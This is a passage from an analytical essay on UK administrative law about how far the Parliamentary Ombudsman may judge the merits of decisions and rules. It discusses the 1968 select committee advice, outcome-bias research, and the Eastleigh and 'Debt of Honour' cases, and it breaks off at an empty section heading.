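The committee was offering Compton much of what the House of Lords had refused to put in the Act a year earlier, when it voted down Lord Reay's amendment on arbitrary and unreasonable decisions. A committee of MPs cannot amend a statute, and Compton could follow the advice only because the Act left "maladministration" undefined. Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration* includes part of Lord Denning's later Bradford judgment, in which he said that the ombudsman was meant to build up a body of case law on the word. But according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 13 Guidance on answering the critical questions*, a study guide to administrative law, he also said that the meaning of the word is a question of law. A court can therefore rule that an ombudsman has interpreted it too broadly.

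Compton announced in the 1968-69 session that he was acting on the advice. His successor, Sir Alan Marre, told the committee that he would follow it too. According to Wheare, Marre was as cautious as Compton, and justified this by citing the committee's remark that such cases "will be and should be rare".

In a 1970 essay, the constitutional scholar Geoffrey Marshall took the advice to mean that a wholly meritless decision must have come from a faulty process. "Thus the stuffing is knocked out of section 12", he wrote, and he thought the section had always deserved it. He also observed that in a number of cases the new approach was hard to distinguish from the old, and that Compton still seemed to be "fighting shy" of the merits.

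Later evidence supports the second comment. In 1977 JUSTICE, the lawyers' association behind the Whyatt report, was still proposing that the ombudsman should have power to report on unreasonable, unjust or oppressive decisions. It would have had little reason to do so if the extension had already given the ombudsman that power. In *The Parliamentary Ombudsman*, a review of the office's first forty years, Kirkham (2007) thought it unclear whether anyone had ever really acted on the committee's advice.

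### Evidence of a fault, or a fault in itself

The extension can be read in two ways. On the evidence reading, a terrible decision is a sign that something went wrong in how it was made, even though the investigator has not found what. On the quality reading, a decision that no sensible person could defend is itself maladministration, however carefully officials made it.

The committee wrote that the ombudsman might "infer" a fault in how the decision was taken, which favours the evidence reading. Marshall's summary changed "might" to "must", which brings the two readings much closer together. If the ombudsman has to infer a fault whenever a decision is bad enough, good paperwork cannot rebut the inference, and the requirement to find a fault becomes a formality.

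Kirkham takes the quality reading, arguing that a decision "wholly unreasonable to most rationally minded people" is a clear example of maladministration. He admits that this is more controversial than letting an ombudsman look at the merits after finding some other fault. The only support he cites is the committee's 1968 advice, which does not quite match his claim.

An invented case, based on Lord Gardiner's invalid carriages, shows where the readings differ. The ministry has one carriage left. It refuses the carriage to a man who cannot leave his house without one, and gives it to a man with a slight limp. If the file shows that a clerk swapped the two medical reports, the ombudsman has found an ordinary process fault and does not need to infer one.

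Suppose instead that the file contains both applications, both medical reports and the single word "refused", and nobody remembers the case. Here the evidence reading makes a difference. Under his original approach, Compton could have criticised little beyond the missing reasons. Under the committee's advice, he could say that an official who had read and understood the reports was very unlikely to have made this decision, and ask the ministry to reconsider it.

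Now suppose the file contains a long, careful minute showing that the official read everything. He gave more weight to the slightly lower cost of delivering to the man with the limp, who lived nearer the depot, than to the other man's confinement to his house. Cost is a relevant consideration, and the official left nothing out. The ombudsman can probably go no further on the evidence reading, because the file contains an explanation for the decision and no sign of fault in how the official made it. The decision is still maladministration on the quality reading, because nobody sensible would weigh the two factors that way. Reay meant his amendment for exactly this sort of case.

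A supporter of the evidence reading could answer that a carefully written minute does not prove what the official was really thinking, since the official may have disliked the applicant and found a respectable reason afterwards. A strange enough decision is some evidence of this. But an ombudsman who always assumed a hidden motive behind such a decision would in practice be applying the quality reading.

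The example also suggests why the extension changed so little. An ombudsman can investigate, so he will usually find either a fault, which he can report directly, or an explanation that makes the decision look less terrible than it did to the complainant. Treating a very bad decision as evidence of a fault helps him only when the record is too thin to show either, and even then he may be able to criticise the thin record. Compton did not need to infer a fault even in the Sachsenhausen case.

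Kirkham describes an approach that makes the extension even less necessary. When the decision behind a complaint is politically sensitive, he says, the ombudsman's skill normally lies in directing the finding at how officials made or carried out the decision. The ombudsman's 2005 report *Debt of Honour*, on a compensation scheme for British people interned by the Japanese in the Second World War, criticised the Ministry of Defence for announcing the scheme in a misleading way. But the real grievance was a "bloodlink" rule about claimants' ancestry, and Oxford University Press's guide suggests that there would have been no finding without the resentment this rule caused. If so, a substantive objection led the ombudsman to a procedural criticism. That can be fair, provided the procedural fault is real and would have counted as one if the scheme had been popular.

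### What the courts would allow

In a 1988 case about Eastleigh council, Lord Donaldson, who presided over the Court of Appeal, said that maladministration does not concern the quality of the decision itself. The evidence reading is compatible with this statement, because an ombudsman who uses it treats the bad decision as evidence of an earlier fault, and that fault is the maladministration.

The quality reading is much harder to reconcile with Donaldson's statement. The best argument for it is that "perversity" and "arbitrariness" are on Crossman's list, which the courts have accepted as a guide to what "maladministration" covers. They have applied the list to how bodies reach decisions and exercise discretion, and someone who makes an absurd choice has arguably exercised his discretion perversely. Lord Justice Eveleigh also said in the Bradford case that a faulty decision may amount to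 maladministration. But Donaldson's statement is later and plainer, so an ombudsman who expects a public body to challenge his report in court would be wise to base it on the evidence reading.

It may seem odd that the courts are so strict with ombudsmen, because judges themselves sometimes condemn an extremely bad decision as unreasonable. Lawyers call this the *Wednesbury* test, after a case reported in 1948 between a cinema company and Wednesbury Corporation. Oxford University Press' guide includes a question for students on whether ombudsmen could apply the same test when looking for maladministration.

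On the quality reading, ombudsmen could apply something like the court's test, but not necessarily with the same threshold. A decision passes the court's test if even a few reasonable authorities might have made it. It fails Kirkham's test if most rational people would find it wholly unreasonable, so a decision with a few sensible defenders could pass the court's test and fail his. The High Court ruled in *Rapp* that ombudsmen need not adopt judges' tests, which leaves room for this difference. A lower threshold might also be easier to justify for an ombudsman, who can only recommend, than for a judge, who can quash decisions. But lowering the threshold brings the ombudsman closer to reviewing the merits.

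Keeping to the court's threshold causes a different problem. A decision that fails the test is unlawful, so the quality reading would apply mainly to cases that section 5(2) of the Act normally leaves to the courts. The problem is less serious in practice, because the section allows exceptions and, according to the guide, judges have been reluctant to say that ombudsmen should refuse such cases.

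Judges also have more reason than ombudsmen to infer a fault from the decision itself. A court works mainly from the evidence that the two sides put before it. If that evidence does not show how a body reached an absurd decision, the absurdity may be the best evidence of a fault available. An ombudsman can usually investigate how the decision was made and can find information that the complainant never had.

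| | Evidence reading | Quality reading | Unreasonableness in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a terrible decision is | A sign of an earlier fault | Maladministration in itself | A breach of the law |
| Whether a careful file is an answer | Usually | No | No, if no reasonable authority could have made the decision |
| What can follow | A request to review the decision | A request to review the decision | An order quashing the decision |

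### How much a bad result proves

The evidence reading assumes that terrible decisions come from faulty processes much more often than from sound ones. Nobody has measured this for government departments, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate how the inference works and when it fails.

Suppose that officials make 1,000 decisions, 100 of which involve a process fault. Suppose also that 20% of the faulty processes lead to a thoroughly bad decision, compared with 1% of the sound ones, and that 40% of the faulty processes lead to a merely debatable decision, one that sensible people would disagree about, compared with 30% of the sound ones.

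| Decision (invented figures) | From 100 faulty processes | From 900 sound processes | Chance that the process was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughly bad | 20 | 9 | 20 in 29, or about 69% |
| Merely debatable | 40 | 270 | 40 in 310, or about 13% |
| Unobjectionable | 40 | 621 | 40 in 661, or about 6% |

Before looking at the decision, an investigator should put the chance of a fault at 10%. A thoroughly bad decision raises it to about 69%. The same calculation in the form of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is

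(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.020 ÷ 0.029 ≈ 0.69.

A debatable decision raises the chance of a faulty process only from 10% to about 13%. In this example, a faulty process is 20 times as likely as a sound one to produce a thoroughly bad decision, but only one and a third times as likely to produce a debatable one. The inference therefore works only for very bad decisions, and the committee was right to ask for a decision that was "thoroughly" bad. An ombudsman who inferred fault from decisions he merely disagreed with would be wrong about seven times in eight.

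Even among the 29 thoroughly bad decisions, 9 came from officials who had done nothing wrong in reaching them. A 69% chance of a fault seems ample reason to ask a department to look at a decision again, which is all the committee suggested, but it is a poor basis for announcing that particular officials were at fault.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If sound processes produced very bad decisions 5% of the time instead of 1%, the chance of a fault would fall from 69% to about 31%. A rate that high could occur in work such as child protection, where careful people have to choose quickly between bad options. If the rate stayed at 1% but only 2% of all decisions involved a process fault, the chance would be about 29%. The inference is therefore weakest against a well-run department doing difficult work. An ombudsman cannot calculate this with real figures, but he can ask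 how often a careful official in that job would make a decision like the one he is reviewing.

### Whether reviewers can keep to the extreme

All this assumes that an investigator can tell a thoroughly bad decision from a debatable one. The committee made that harder by telling Compton to judge a decision by its effect on the person complaining. Psychologists have found that people tend to think worse of a decision when they know it turned out badly, even if only by chance, and call this outcome bias.

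Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, accepted that a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, particularly if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This is the evidence reading, and it confirms that the inference is most useful when the file contains little information. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether people still rely on the result when they already have all the relevant information, so they told their subjects the odds that the decision-maker had faced.

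In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. In one, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The man recovered in one version and died in another. The students rated the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly right, and the opposite decision would have been inexcusable) to –3 (wrong and inexcusable). They were told to judge the quality of the thinking.

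The students gave the physician an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and –0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 of a point. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9.3%, and gave both the same rating in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. One was unsure and seven said no, but those seven had still rated the successes higher.

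The next three experiments dealt with some obvious objections. One was that the students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the description said. In the third experiment, 40 students judged people choosing between simple gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In 60% of pairs they still rated the choice higher when it paid off, and in about 12% they rated it lower. They even rated people lower for taking a safe sum if the gamble they had refused would have won. Another objection was that the students might have taken "a bad decision" to mean one that ended badly. In the fourth experiment the researchers asked everyone about this and left out the ratings of those who thought results should count. The bias remained but was small, about 3 points on a scale of 60.

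In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing packs of cards for them both, and that each would get $20 if the card drawn was red. One pack was half red and the other had an unknown mix. Each student saw only one version. When the classmate started with the unknown pack and won twice, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate started with the same pack and lost twice, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Yet the losing classmate had reasoned better, because drawing a black card from the unknown pack was a reason to change packs. The winning classmate changed packs despite drawing a red card.

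The first experiment had only twenty students, but a larger study found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, having published their analysis plan beforehand. Each person saw only one version, as someone handling a real complaint would. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Only 44 participants said that results should not count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

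These averages should partly reassure ombudsmen. Participants rated the decision lower when the patient died, but on average they still thought it correct and nowhere near inexcusable. The bias seems to move a defensible decision about one step down a seven-point scale. But ratings varied much more after a failure (standard deviation 1.47) than after a success (0.81), so some people's judgments probably moved several steps. This variation matters because each complainant gets a single investigator, whom the bias may affect much more than it affected the average participant.

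The inference becomes unreliable if the investigator's standard for a thoroughly bad decision slips even a little. Suppose, in the invented figures above, that an investigator upset by the harm mistakes one debatable decision in ten for a thoroughly bad one. This adds 4 decisions with a faulty process and 27 with a sound one to the original 20 and 9. He now calls 60 decisions thoroughly bad, of which 24 involved a fault. The chance of a fault has dropped from 69% to 40%, so he will be wrong more often than right if he infers one.

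Experts might do better than students and online volunteers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested 112 practising anaesthetists on 21 real cases in which a patient had come to harm. For each case the researchers wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or a permanent one temporary. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study. They rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of what a reasonable and prudent anaesthetist would do.

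In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was worse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The injury changed many verdicts even though the reviewers were specialists judging work in their own field. However, they worked from short standardised summaries and had no written standard. An ombudsman can question the people involved and has to explain which standard he is applying. Both should reduce the effect of the outcome on his judgment, though the experiment does not show by how much.

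A more recent study comes closer to an ombudsman's position, because its participants read the findings of an investigation before giving their views. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three hospital incidents and varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. The participants were members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 patient safety experts. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. This small difference may mean that the outcome sways people less when they have read the findings. The harm to the patient made no real difference to how avoidable they thought the incident was. It had more effect on how important they thought an investigation was, which rose from 4.09 to 4.73. The experts showed the same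 bias to a lesser degree.

A further risk is that an ombudsman who starts from a terrible result will find more fault with the process because of it. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an experiment at a Dutch medical centre in which 62 supervisors marked trainee family doctors' diagnoses out of 10, with 5 or less counting as inadequate. They gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the trainee had done the same thing. They also made more criticisms when the patient did badly. Most of their comments were about the trainee's process. It seems that people who know about a bad result can find more wrong with an identical process, and sincerely describe what they find as process faults. An ombudsman's finding may therefore be influenced a good deal by the merits of a decision even if it never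 mentions them.

*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated an experiment on whether chance results affect people's judgments of how ethical a decision was, and its main planned analysis did not reproduce the original finding of outcome bias. The evidence for outcome bias is stronger in judgments of competence and care, which are closer to what an ombudsman judges, than in judgments of ethics.

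The experiments also concern luck, which plays no part in many complaints. When the Foreign Office refused to compensate a former prisoner, the effect on him was certain from the start, and officials should have considered it. An ombudsman who counts that effect against the decision is not relying on hindsight. Hindsight is a greater danger when the harm came later and might not have happened, as when a council leaves a child with a family and the child is then hurt. The committee's phrase "effect upon the aggrieved person" covers both situations. Wording limited to the effect that officials could have foreseen would have been safer, and would also fit the rule against hindsight that the High Court later set out in *Rapp*.

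Baron and Hershey found that knowing about the bias does not remove it. They suggest reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. An ombudsman's office could do this by giving a second investigator the file only up to the day of the decision and asking whether a sensible official could have made the same decision. If the second investigator also finds the decision indefensible without knowing the outcome, the office has much better grounds for inferring a fault.

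## Questioning the rule behind a decision

Sometimes a sensible official would have made the same decision because the rules required it. The Sachsenhausen case could easily have turned out this way. If the aerial photograph had shown the cells outside the wire, and officials had interviewed every survivor and judged the conditions fairly, Captain Starr, who painted huts in the main compound, would still have qualified automatically. But Colonel Stevens, who spent six months in handcuffs, would have had to prove that his treatment was as bad as a concentration camp's, and might have failed.

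In a version of the case where officials lose no papers and ignore no witnesses, the men's complaint is about Rab Butler's two-part test. Sir Edmund Compton accepted that he could not question the merits of that test.

### Is a bad rule bad administration?

Sir John Whyatt's 1961 report put complaints about the law behind a decision outside the ombudsman's work. In a paragraph that Wheare quotes, Whyatt argued that people who object to an official act merely because it gives effect to an objectionable law are complaining about "bad laws", not bad administration. On this view, they should ask Parliament to change the law.

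Wheare, a political scientist who had sat on the Franks committee, replied in 1973 that many of these complaints are about both. An official who breaks the law is clearly guilty of maladministration, but one who obeys it may be too. A bad law can make bad administration possible, or even compulsory. It may be ambiguous, obscure or self-contradictory, or it may contain discrimination or injustice that officials reproduce every time they apply it.

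Wheare accepted that the remedy depends on who made the rule. If the rule is in an Act of Parliament, officials may have no choice, and the remedy may have to "reach back to Parliament". If officials wrote the rule themselves, the complainant may have a remedy against their department.

His argument works best for ambiguous rules. Two clerks will read an ambiguous rule differently, as in Lord Gardiner's example of the invalid carriages, and an investigator can criticise the inconsistency without deciding what the rule should be. But officials can apply a clear but cruel rule promptly, consistently and politely, so anyone who calls the result maladministration is saying that the rule is wrong.

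Even so, Wheare has a good point about rules that departments write for themselves, since writing them is part of a department's administration. It would be odd if an ombudsman could examine how a clerk applied a rule to one person but not how the clerk's superiors came to impose it on thousands. Whyatt's view suits Acts of Parliament much better than internal instructions that no MP has voted on. Wheare admired New Zealand's 1962 law, which avoids the word "maladministration" and expressly lets the ombudsman report on a decision that followed an unjust rule.

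British ministers had conceded part of this before the ombudsman started work. On 15 March 1967, when the Commons accepted the final wording of the merits bar, the Conservative MP Dame Irene Ward asked whether the ombudsman could point out a weakness in the law behind a complaint. Another Conservative, Sir Douglas Glover, wondered whether the ombudsman could blame MPs for passing legislation too "verbose or opaque" to administer. According to Hansard, the minister Niall MacDermot answered that the ombudsman could draw attention in his report to any defect in the law that was leading to maladministration.

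Ward asked whether this covered injustices in the law as well as weak law. MacDermot said that the ombudsman was concerned with injustice arising from maladministration. But he added that if administrative procedures led to injustice because of a statute or other legislation, the ombudsman would be entitled to say so, and he imagined that the ombudsman would.

This assurance left it unclear what the ombudsman could say if officials had applied a harsh law perfectly, because MacDermot kept returning to maladministration. The Act does not contain the assurance, so it also had no legal force.

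### The bad rule extension

In 1968 the select committee of MPs advised Compton that if he concluded a departmental rule was causing injustice, he could draw the department's attention to it and ask whether it needed review. This advice, the bad rule extension, came in the same report that allowed him to infer a fault from a thoroughly bad decision.

The procedure starts with a complaint from someone the rule has hurt, since the ombudsman cannot search a department's rulebook for harsh provisions. If he finds that officials applied the rule correctly but it still caused hardship, he can ask whether the department has reviewed the rule in light of that hardship. If it has not, he can suggest that it do so.

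If the department has reviewed the rule, the ombudsman can examine how it did so, because a review is an administrative action. He might ask whether officials had the facts of the case, or whether they told the minister how many other people were affected. But the department decides whether to change the rule. Compton stressed this when he accepted the committee's advice in the 1968-69 session.

In the imagined version of Sachsenhausen, Compton could have pointed out that Starr qualified for payment under the test but Stevens did not, and asked whether the Foreign Office had reconsidered the test since discovering this. The Foreign Office might have replied that any dividing line produces some odd results, and that £1 million would not go far if it also had to cover ordinary prisoners of war. If officials had considered the matter properly, Compton could have done nothing more.

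Under the extension, an ombudsman who objects to what a rule says asks whether anyone has reconsidered it. He does not have to accuse anyone of a fault, or infer a hidden one as he does with a very bad decision. He must still form some view of the rule's merits, because he asks for a review only if he thinks the rule causes injustice. But a department can satisfy him with a careful review that leaves the rule unchanged.

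The committee returned to the subject in 1969 to consider statutory orders, which ministers make under powers in an Act. Many of these are Statutory Instruments, which another committee of MPs already examined. The select committee did not want to intrude on that committee's work, so it advised Compton not to investigate the making of Statutory Instruments, and he accepted this advice too.

| Kind of rule | What the ombudsman could do | Authority |
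|---|---|---|
| Departmental rule | Ask the department to consider a review if the rule caused injustice | Select committee, 1968 |
| Statutory order that is not a Statutory Instrument | Investigate how the department made the order and later reviewed it | Select committee, 1969 |
| Statutory Instrument | Investigate only what the department had done to review how it was working | Select committee, 1969 |
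| Act of Parliament | Point out a defect in a report | MacDermot's assurance, 1967 |

It was sensible to avoid having two committees check the same document. It was also sensible to let the ombudsman ask about later reviews of an instrument, because MPs reading a new one cannot know everyone it will hurt. The result can still seem arbitrary to a complainant. A department might put the same harsh rule in an internal circular, a statutory order or a Statutory Instrument, and the ombudsman could investigate how the rule was made only in the first two cases.

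### The Eastleigh sewer

The committee had told the ombudsman he could ask about a rule. In 1988 the Court of Appeal considered whether a local ombudsman could go further and find maladministration in a council's policy. Estates Gazette's *R v Local Commissioner for Administration for the South, West, Midlands, Leicestershire* sets out the facts.

In 1977 a builder put up six houses in Eastleigh and laid their shared private sewer at a gradient of 1 in 140, shallower than the recommended 1 in 80. The sewer gave trouble, and the householders had to pay for repairs. One of them complained to the local ombudsman about the council, which was responsible for enforcing the building regulations.

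The council could be called on to inspect building work at nine stages. Because its staff were overworked, it inspected at only four, and it made no random checks. The ombudsman criticised this system and recommended that when officers missed an inspection, they take special care at the final one. He also found that they had not inspected this sewer fully or properly. Tests on the pipes at each house had revealed some deficiencies, which should have alerted them. He concluded that the council's maladministration had probably caused the complainant injustice, and that the council should contribute to the cost of the repairs.

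The council went to court, relying on the merits bar for local government. In July 1987 Mr Justice Nolan agreed that the ombudsman had exceeded his powers, but declined to quash the report. According to Oxford University Press's *Ombudsmen*, a set of case notes, he thought the council could publish its own reply. Both sides appealed.

The Court of Appeal distinguished the policy from how officers had carried it out. The council had to decide how to use a limited number of inspectors, and the ombudsman could not find maladministration in its decision to inspect at four stages. But an officer who does inspect a sewer should make sure that the builder has constructed it properly. Failing to do so is a fault in administration, which the ombudsman could criticise. By a majority, the court therefore held that he had not breached the merits bar.

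Lord Justice Taylor dissented on this point. It is open to some doubt, because the ombudsman had criticised the system as well as the officers. The ombudsman's proposal for a more careful final inspection could be seen as a better policy rather than better execution of the existing one. The distinction between policy and execution is also hard to apply when a policy leaves officers too little time to do the work properly.

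The ombudsman still lost, because a different majority held that he had not shown that the maladministration caused injustice. He had concluded that, on the balance of probabilities, the failure to inspect properly had led to the cost of the repairs, but the majority thought this was too doubtful to support a finding of injustice. According to the case notes, he could not say that good administration would have prevented the problem. This may explain why the majority rejected his finding, even though civil courts usually decide facts on the balance of probabilities.

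The judges disagreed about whether the ombudsman had properly found maladministration and whether he had shown that it caused injustice. Lord Donaldson would have upheld him on both points, and Taylor would have ruled against him on both. The third judge upheld him only on maladministration, and that became the decision of the court, with Lord Donaldson dissenting on injustice.

A later case suggests that the householder might have done better with a smaller claim. In *Regina v Commissioner for Local Administration ex parte S* (1998), Mr Justice Collins held that a complainant must show some prejudice, not just a feeling of unfair treatment, but that a lost opportunity may be enough. The Eastleigh officers had arguably deprived the householder of a chance that somebody would notice the gradient in time, even if nobody could say that they would have. An ombudsman who described the injustice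 this way would probably have recommended a smaller payment.

The Court of Appeal declared the ombudsman's conclusion of no effect. It also rejected Nolan's idea that the council could just publish a reply. In 2010, the High Court considered *Eastleigh* in *R (on the application of Gallagher and another) v Basildon District Council*, reported by Estates Gazette. It held that a local ombudsman's findings of maladministration and injustice bind the council unless it challenges the report in court.

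*Eastleigh* stops an ombudsman from finding fault with a policy merely because he would have preferred another, but does not clearly stop him from asking a council to reconsider its policy. Following the 1968 advice, the ombudsman could have asked whether the council had reviewed its policy of four inspections in light of what happened to the sewer, and left the answer to the council.

### "A Debt of Honour"

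In November 2000 the British government announced payments of £10,000 to surviving members of the British groups that Japan had held prisoner during the Second World War. The minister, Dr Lewis Moonie, said the country owed them "a debt of honour". The groups included "British civilians who were interned", and he mentioned no further condition for civilians.

Jack Hayward applied the following month. He came from Shanghai, where the Japanese had interned him and his parents as British subjects in 1943, when he was a boy. His father came from India and his mother from Iraq. Hayward moved to Britain in 1946, did his national service in the Royal Air Force and became a professor at Oxford. In June 2001 the agency running the scheme refused to pay him because he did not meet what officials called the bloodlink criterion. It required civilians to have been born in the United Kingdom or to have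 a parent or grandparent who was born there.

In *A Debt of Honour* (2005), Ann Abraham, then Parliamentary Ombudsman, reconstructed how this had happened. Officials from several departments first met to discuss a scheme on Friday 27 October 2000, and had until two o'clock on Monday to contribute to a paper for ministers. Moonie announced the scheme eight days after that deadline. One of the Defence Secretary's private secretaries had warned of "a rather alarming degree of imprecision" about who was eligible. Another official wanted to take the words "UK citizens" out of the publicity, and noted, "We can interpret 'British' as we want!"

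The agency paid about 14,000 claims in February 2001, mostly from former prisoners of war and their widows. Officials did not agree on the bloodlink criterion until March. In April the acting head of the agency warned that the criterion would exclude about 800 people, many of whom had lived in Britain for more than fifty years, and that it would be "impossible to defend on grounds of fairness and logic". Moonie approved it in June.

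An association of former internees challenged the criterion in court and lost. Mr Justice Scott Baker said in 2002 that he understood the feelings of people who had been "British enough to be interned" but did not qualify for the money. But he had to decide whether the criterion was unlawful, not whether it was unjust. The Court of Appeal agreed with him in April 2003, although it thought the government had introduced the scheme badly.

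Abraham then took up Hayward's complaint. She did not think it reasonable to expect him to sue, because a case would be expensive and distressing and he had no access to the official files. She treated the bloodlink criterion as a discretionary decision that the government was entitled to make, and said its fairness was not for her to address. She did remark that the criterion was "perhaps surprising" as a way of repaying a debt of honour.

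She found maladministration in four other places:

- The ministry devised the scheme so quickly that it left eligibility unclear.
- The announcement was vague enough to cause confusion.
- When the ministry introduced the criterion, it did not check whether this would lead to unequal treatment of applicants.
- When the agency sent applicants a questionnaire about their parents and grandparents, it did not explain the new criterion.

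The courts had also considered the vague announcement. A public body's clear promise may create a "legitimate expectation", which a court can sometimes enforce, but the judges held that Moonie's words were too imprecise to create one. Abraham found that this imprecision was maladministration. Kirkham concludes that the duties an ombudsman can derive from maladministration may go further than the equivalent legal duties.

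Abraham's criticism of the ministry for not checking the criterion's effects comes closest to the bad rule extension. She recommended that the ministry review the scheme and, if it had paid earlier applicants in Hayward's position, fully reconsider the cases of people like him. She did not tell it to abandon the criterion. The association estimated that about one-sixth of the civilians paid by March 2001 did not meet the criterion. Abraham could not confirm this, because the ministry said it would have to search every file by hand.

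The 1968 committee, however, was concerned with the hardship a rule causes, whereas Abraham was concerned with whether the ministry had treated earlier and later applicants alike. The ministry could have done that by applying the bloodlink criterion to everyone from the start, which would not have helped Hayward.

The ministry agreed to apologise and consider a payment for the distress, but at first refused the review. It argued that Scott Baker had already considered the payments to people without a bloodlink and had accepted that some errors were inevitable. It also said that a deliberate difference in treatment would be a question of law that Hayward could have taken to court.

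### Did the criterion drive the finding?

Timothy Endicott, whose textbook the Oxford University Press guide accompanies, thinks that Abraham would not have found maladministration if people had not resented the bloodlink criterion itself so much. This is probably right as an account of how the investigation began, but it does little to weaken her finding. Ombudsmen respond to complaints, and few people complain about a muddled announcement if they end up receiving £10,000. It would be more serious if Abraham had called the ministry's conduct maladministration only because she disliked the criterion.

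If the ministry had instead excluded anyone who had informed on fellow prisoners, few people would have objected. But suppose it had still announced payments to all interned British civilians, paid thousands of claims before adding the exclusion, and then sent out a questionnaire without explaining why. The announcement would still have been misleading, the questionnaire would still have needed an explanation, and the ministry should still have checked whom it had already paid. These three findings therefore do not depend on the bloodlink criterion being unfair.

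The finding about haste is weaker. The claimants were old and their representatives wanted quick payments. If the hurried scheme had produced sensible rules, people would probably have praised the ministry for its speed.

Endicott's point is strongest against the finding of injustice. Hayward objected to the implication that he was not British enough, and said that money was not his main concern. A clear announcement would have spared him a pointless application and a refusal, but it would have carried the same implication seven months earlier. The ministry similarly objected that Abraham had counted effects of the scheme as a whole as injustice. She answered that Hayward would not have applied if he had known the terms, and so would not have suffered the distress of a refusal. That is a fair answer for part of his distress, but much of the outrage she described was about the criterion.

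### The second investigation

As Abraham finished her report in July 2005, the High Court ruled in another case that the bloodlink criterion was unlawful. Mrs Elias, a former internee, had argued that it discriminated indirectly on racial grounds, while the earlier challenge had failed on different legal arguments. The ruling forced the ministry to redesign the scheme and remove the criterion, whose fairness the ombudsman had declined to judge.

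The ministry also paid £500 to people who had learned of the criterion only when it was applied to them. In January 2007 it announced a further scheme to pay £4,000 for injury to feelings to people it had unlawfully rejected because of their national origin. The Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Defending the Indefensible* (2011) describes what happened to one of them, whom Abraham called Mr A.

Mr A came from Malaya, part of which was then a British protectorate, and was eight when the Japanese took his family to an internment camp in Singapore. The bloodlink criterion had excluded him and his siblings from the original scheme, and they had received the apology and the £500. The agency invited them to apply for the new payment, although it had already decided they could not succeed. It then rejected them, again on grounds of national origin, and wrongly told them that the earlier apology and payment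 had been a mistake. Abraham tried to persuade the ministry to put this right without an investigation, but it refused. Mr A died before the matter was resolved.

This time Abraham criticised the rules themselves. She found that the ministry had based the scheme on irrelevant considerations, and that the scheme's restriction on eligibility was inconsistent with the court judgments and the minister's announcement. She also found that the scheme's design was maladministration because it produced "such unfair, inconsistent and even absurd outcomes". Her other four findings concerned the unclear literature, the invitation to apply, the withdrawal of the apology and the insensitive treatment of Mr A.

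The finding about design goes well beyond her position in 2005, when she did not question the fairness of the bloodlink criterion. It treats a rule's results as a reason for calling the rule maladministration. But it was not the only fault she found. The irrelevant considerations were an ordinary process fault, and the merits bar does not protect a decision that involves one. Officials had also departed from what the minister had decided, so they could hardly claim to be exercising their own discretion.

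Abraham recommended that the Defence Secretary apologise personally and that the ministry pay the siblings and Mr A's widow. Each would receive the £4,000 and a further £5,000 for distress, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Parliamentary Ombudsman reports "worst example in nine years of a government department getting things wrong"*. Abraham also recommended that the ministry review the other applications to the scheme and pay anyone in the same position. The ministry accepted all the recommendations, so it did not ask a court to decide whether an ombudsman may condemn a scheme's design because of its results.

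## What an ombudsman may do after finding maladministration

The merits bar did not prevent Ann Abraham from condemning the design of the 2007 payment scheme, because she had also found a fault in how the ministry devised it. The Act does not set out what an ombudsman may do once the bar no longer applies.

### How far a fault opens the merits

Lord Denning's sequence in the Bradford case, which Legal Action Group reprints, goes from maladministration to injustice with no separate step for judging the merits. But Kirkham reads section 12(3) as implying that an ombudsman can lawfully consider the merits of a decision taken with maladministration, and adds that an ombudsman often could not identify an injustice otherwise. Sir Edmund Compton was more cautious and left any review of the decision to the department.

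These positions differ less than they seem to, because lifting the bar does not let an ombudsman retake the decision. The ombudsman still reports on maladministration and the injustice it caused, and so needs to consider the merits mainly to work out how the fault harmed the complainant and what would remedy it.

Some faults probably do not lift the bar. Suppose the ministry in Lord Gardiner's example considers the injured man's application properly, refuses him an invalid carriage, and then posts the letter to the wrong address. He may deserve an apology for the weeks he spent waiting. But the ministry made the decision itself without fault, so on the natural reading of the Act the ombudsman still may not question its merits.

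If officials refused a man a carriage without reading his medical report, the fault lies in the decision, and the ombudsman must ask what difference it made. The man has lost a carriage if an official who had read the report would have granted it, but much less if the official would have refused anyway. The ombudsman cannot tell which without comparing the strength of the man's claim with that of other people's, which the bar normally prevents. In the *Eastleigh* case, the judges disagreed about whether an ombudsman had been sure enough of what difference the fault had made.

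### The stand at Anfield

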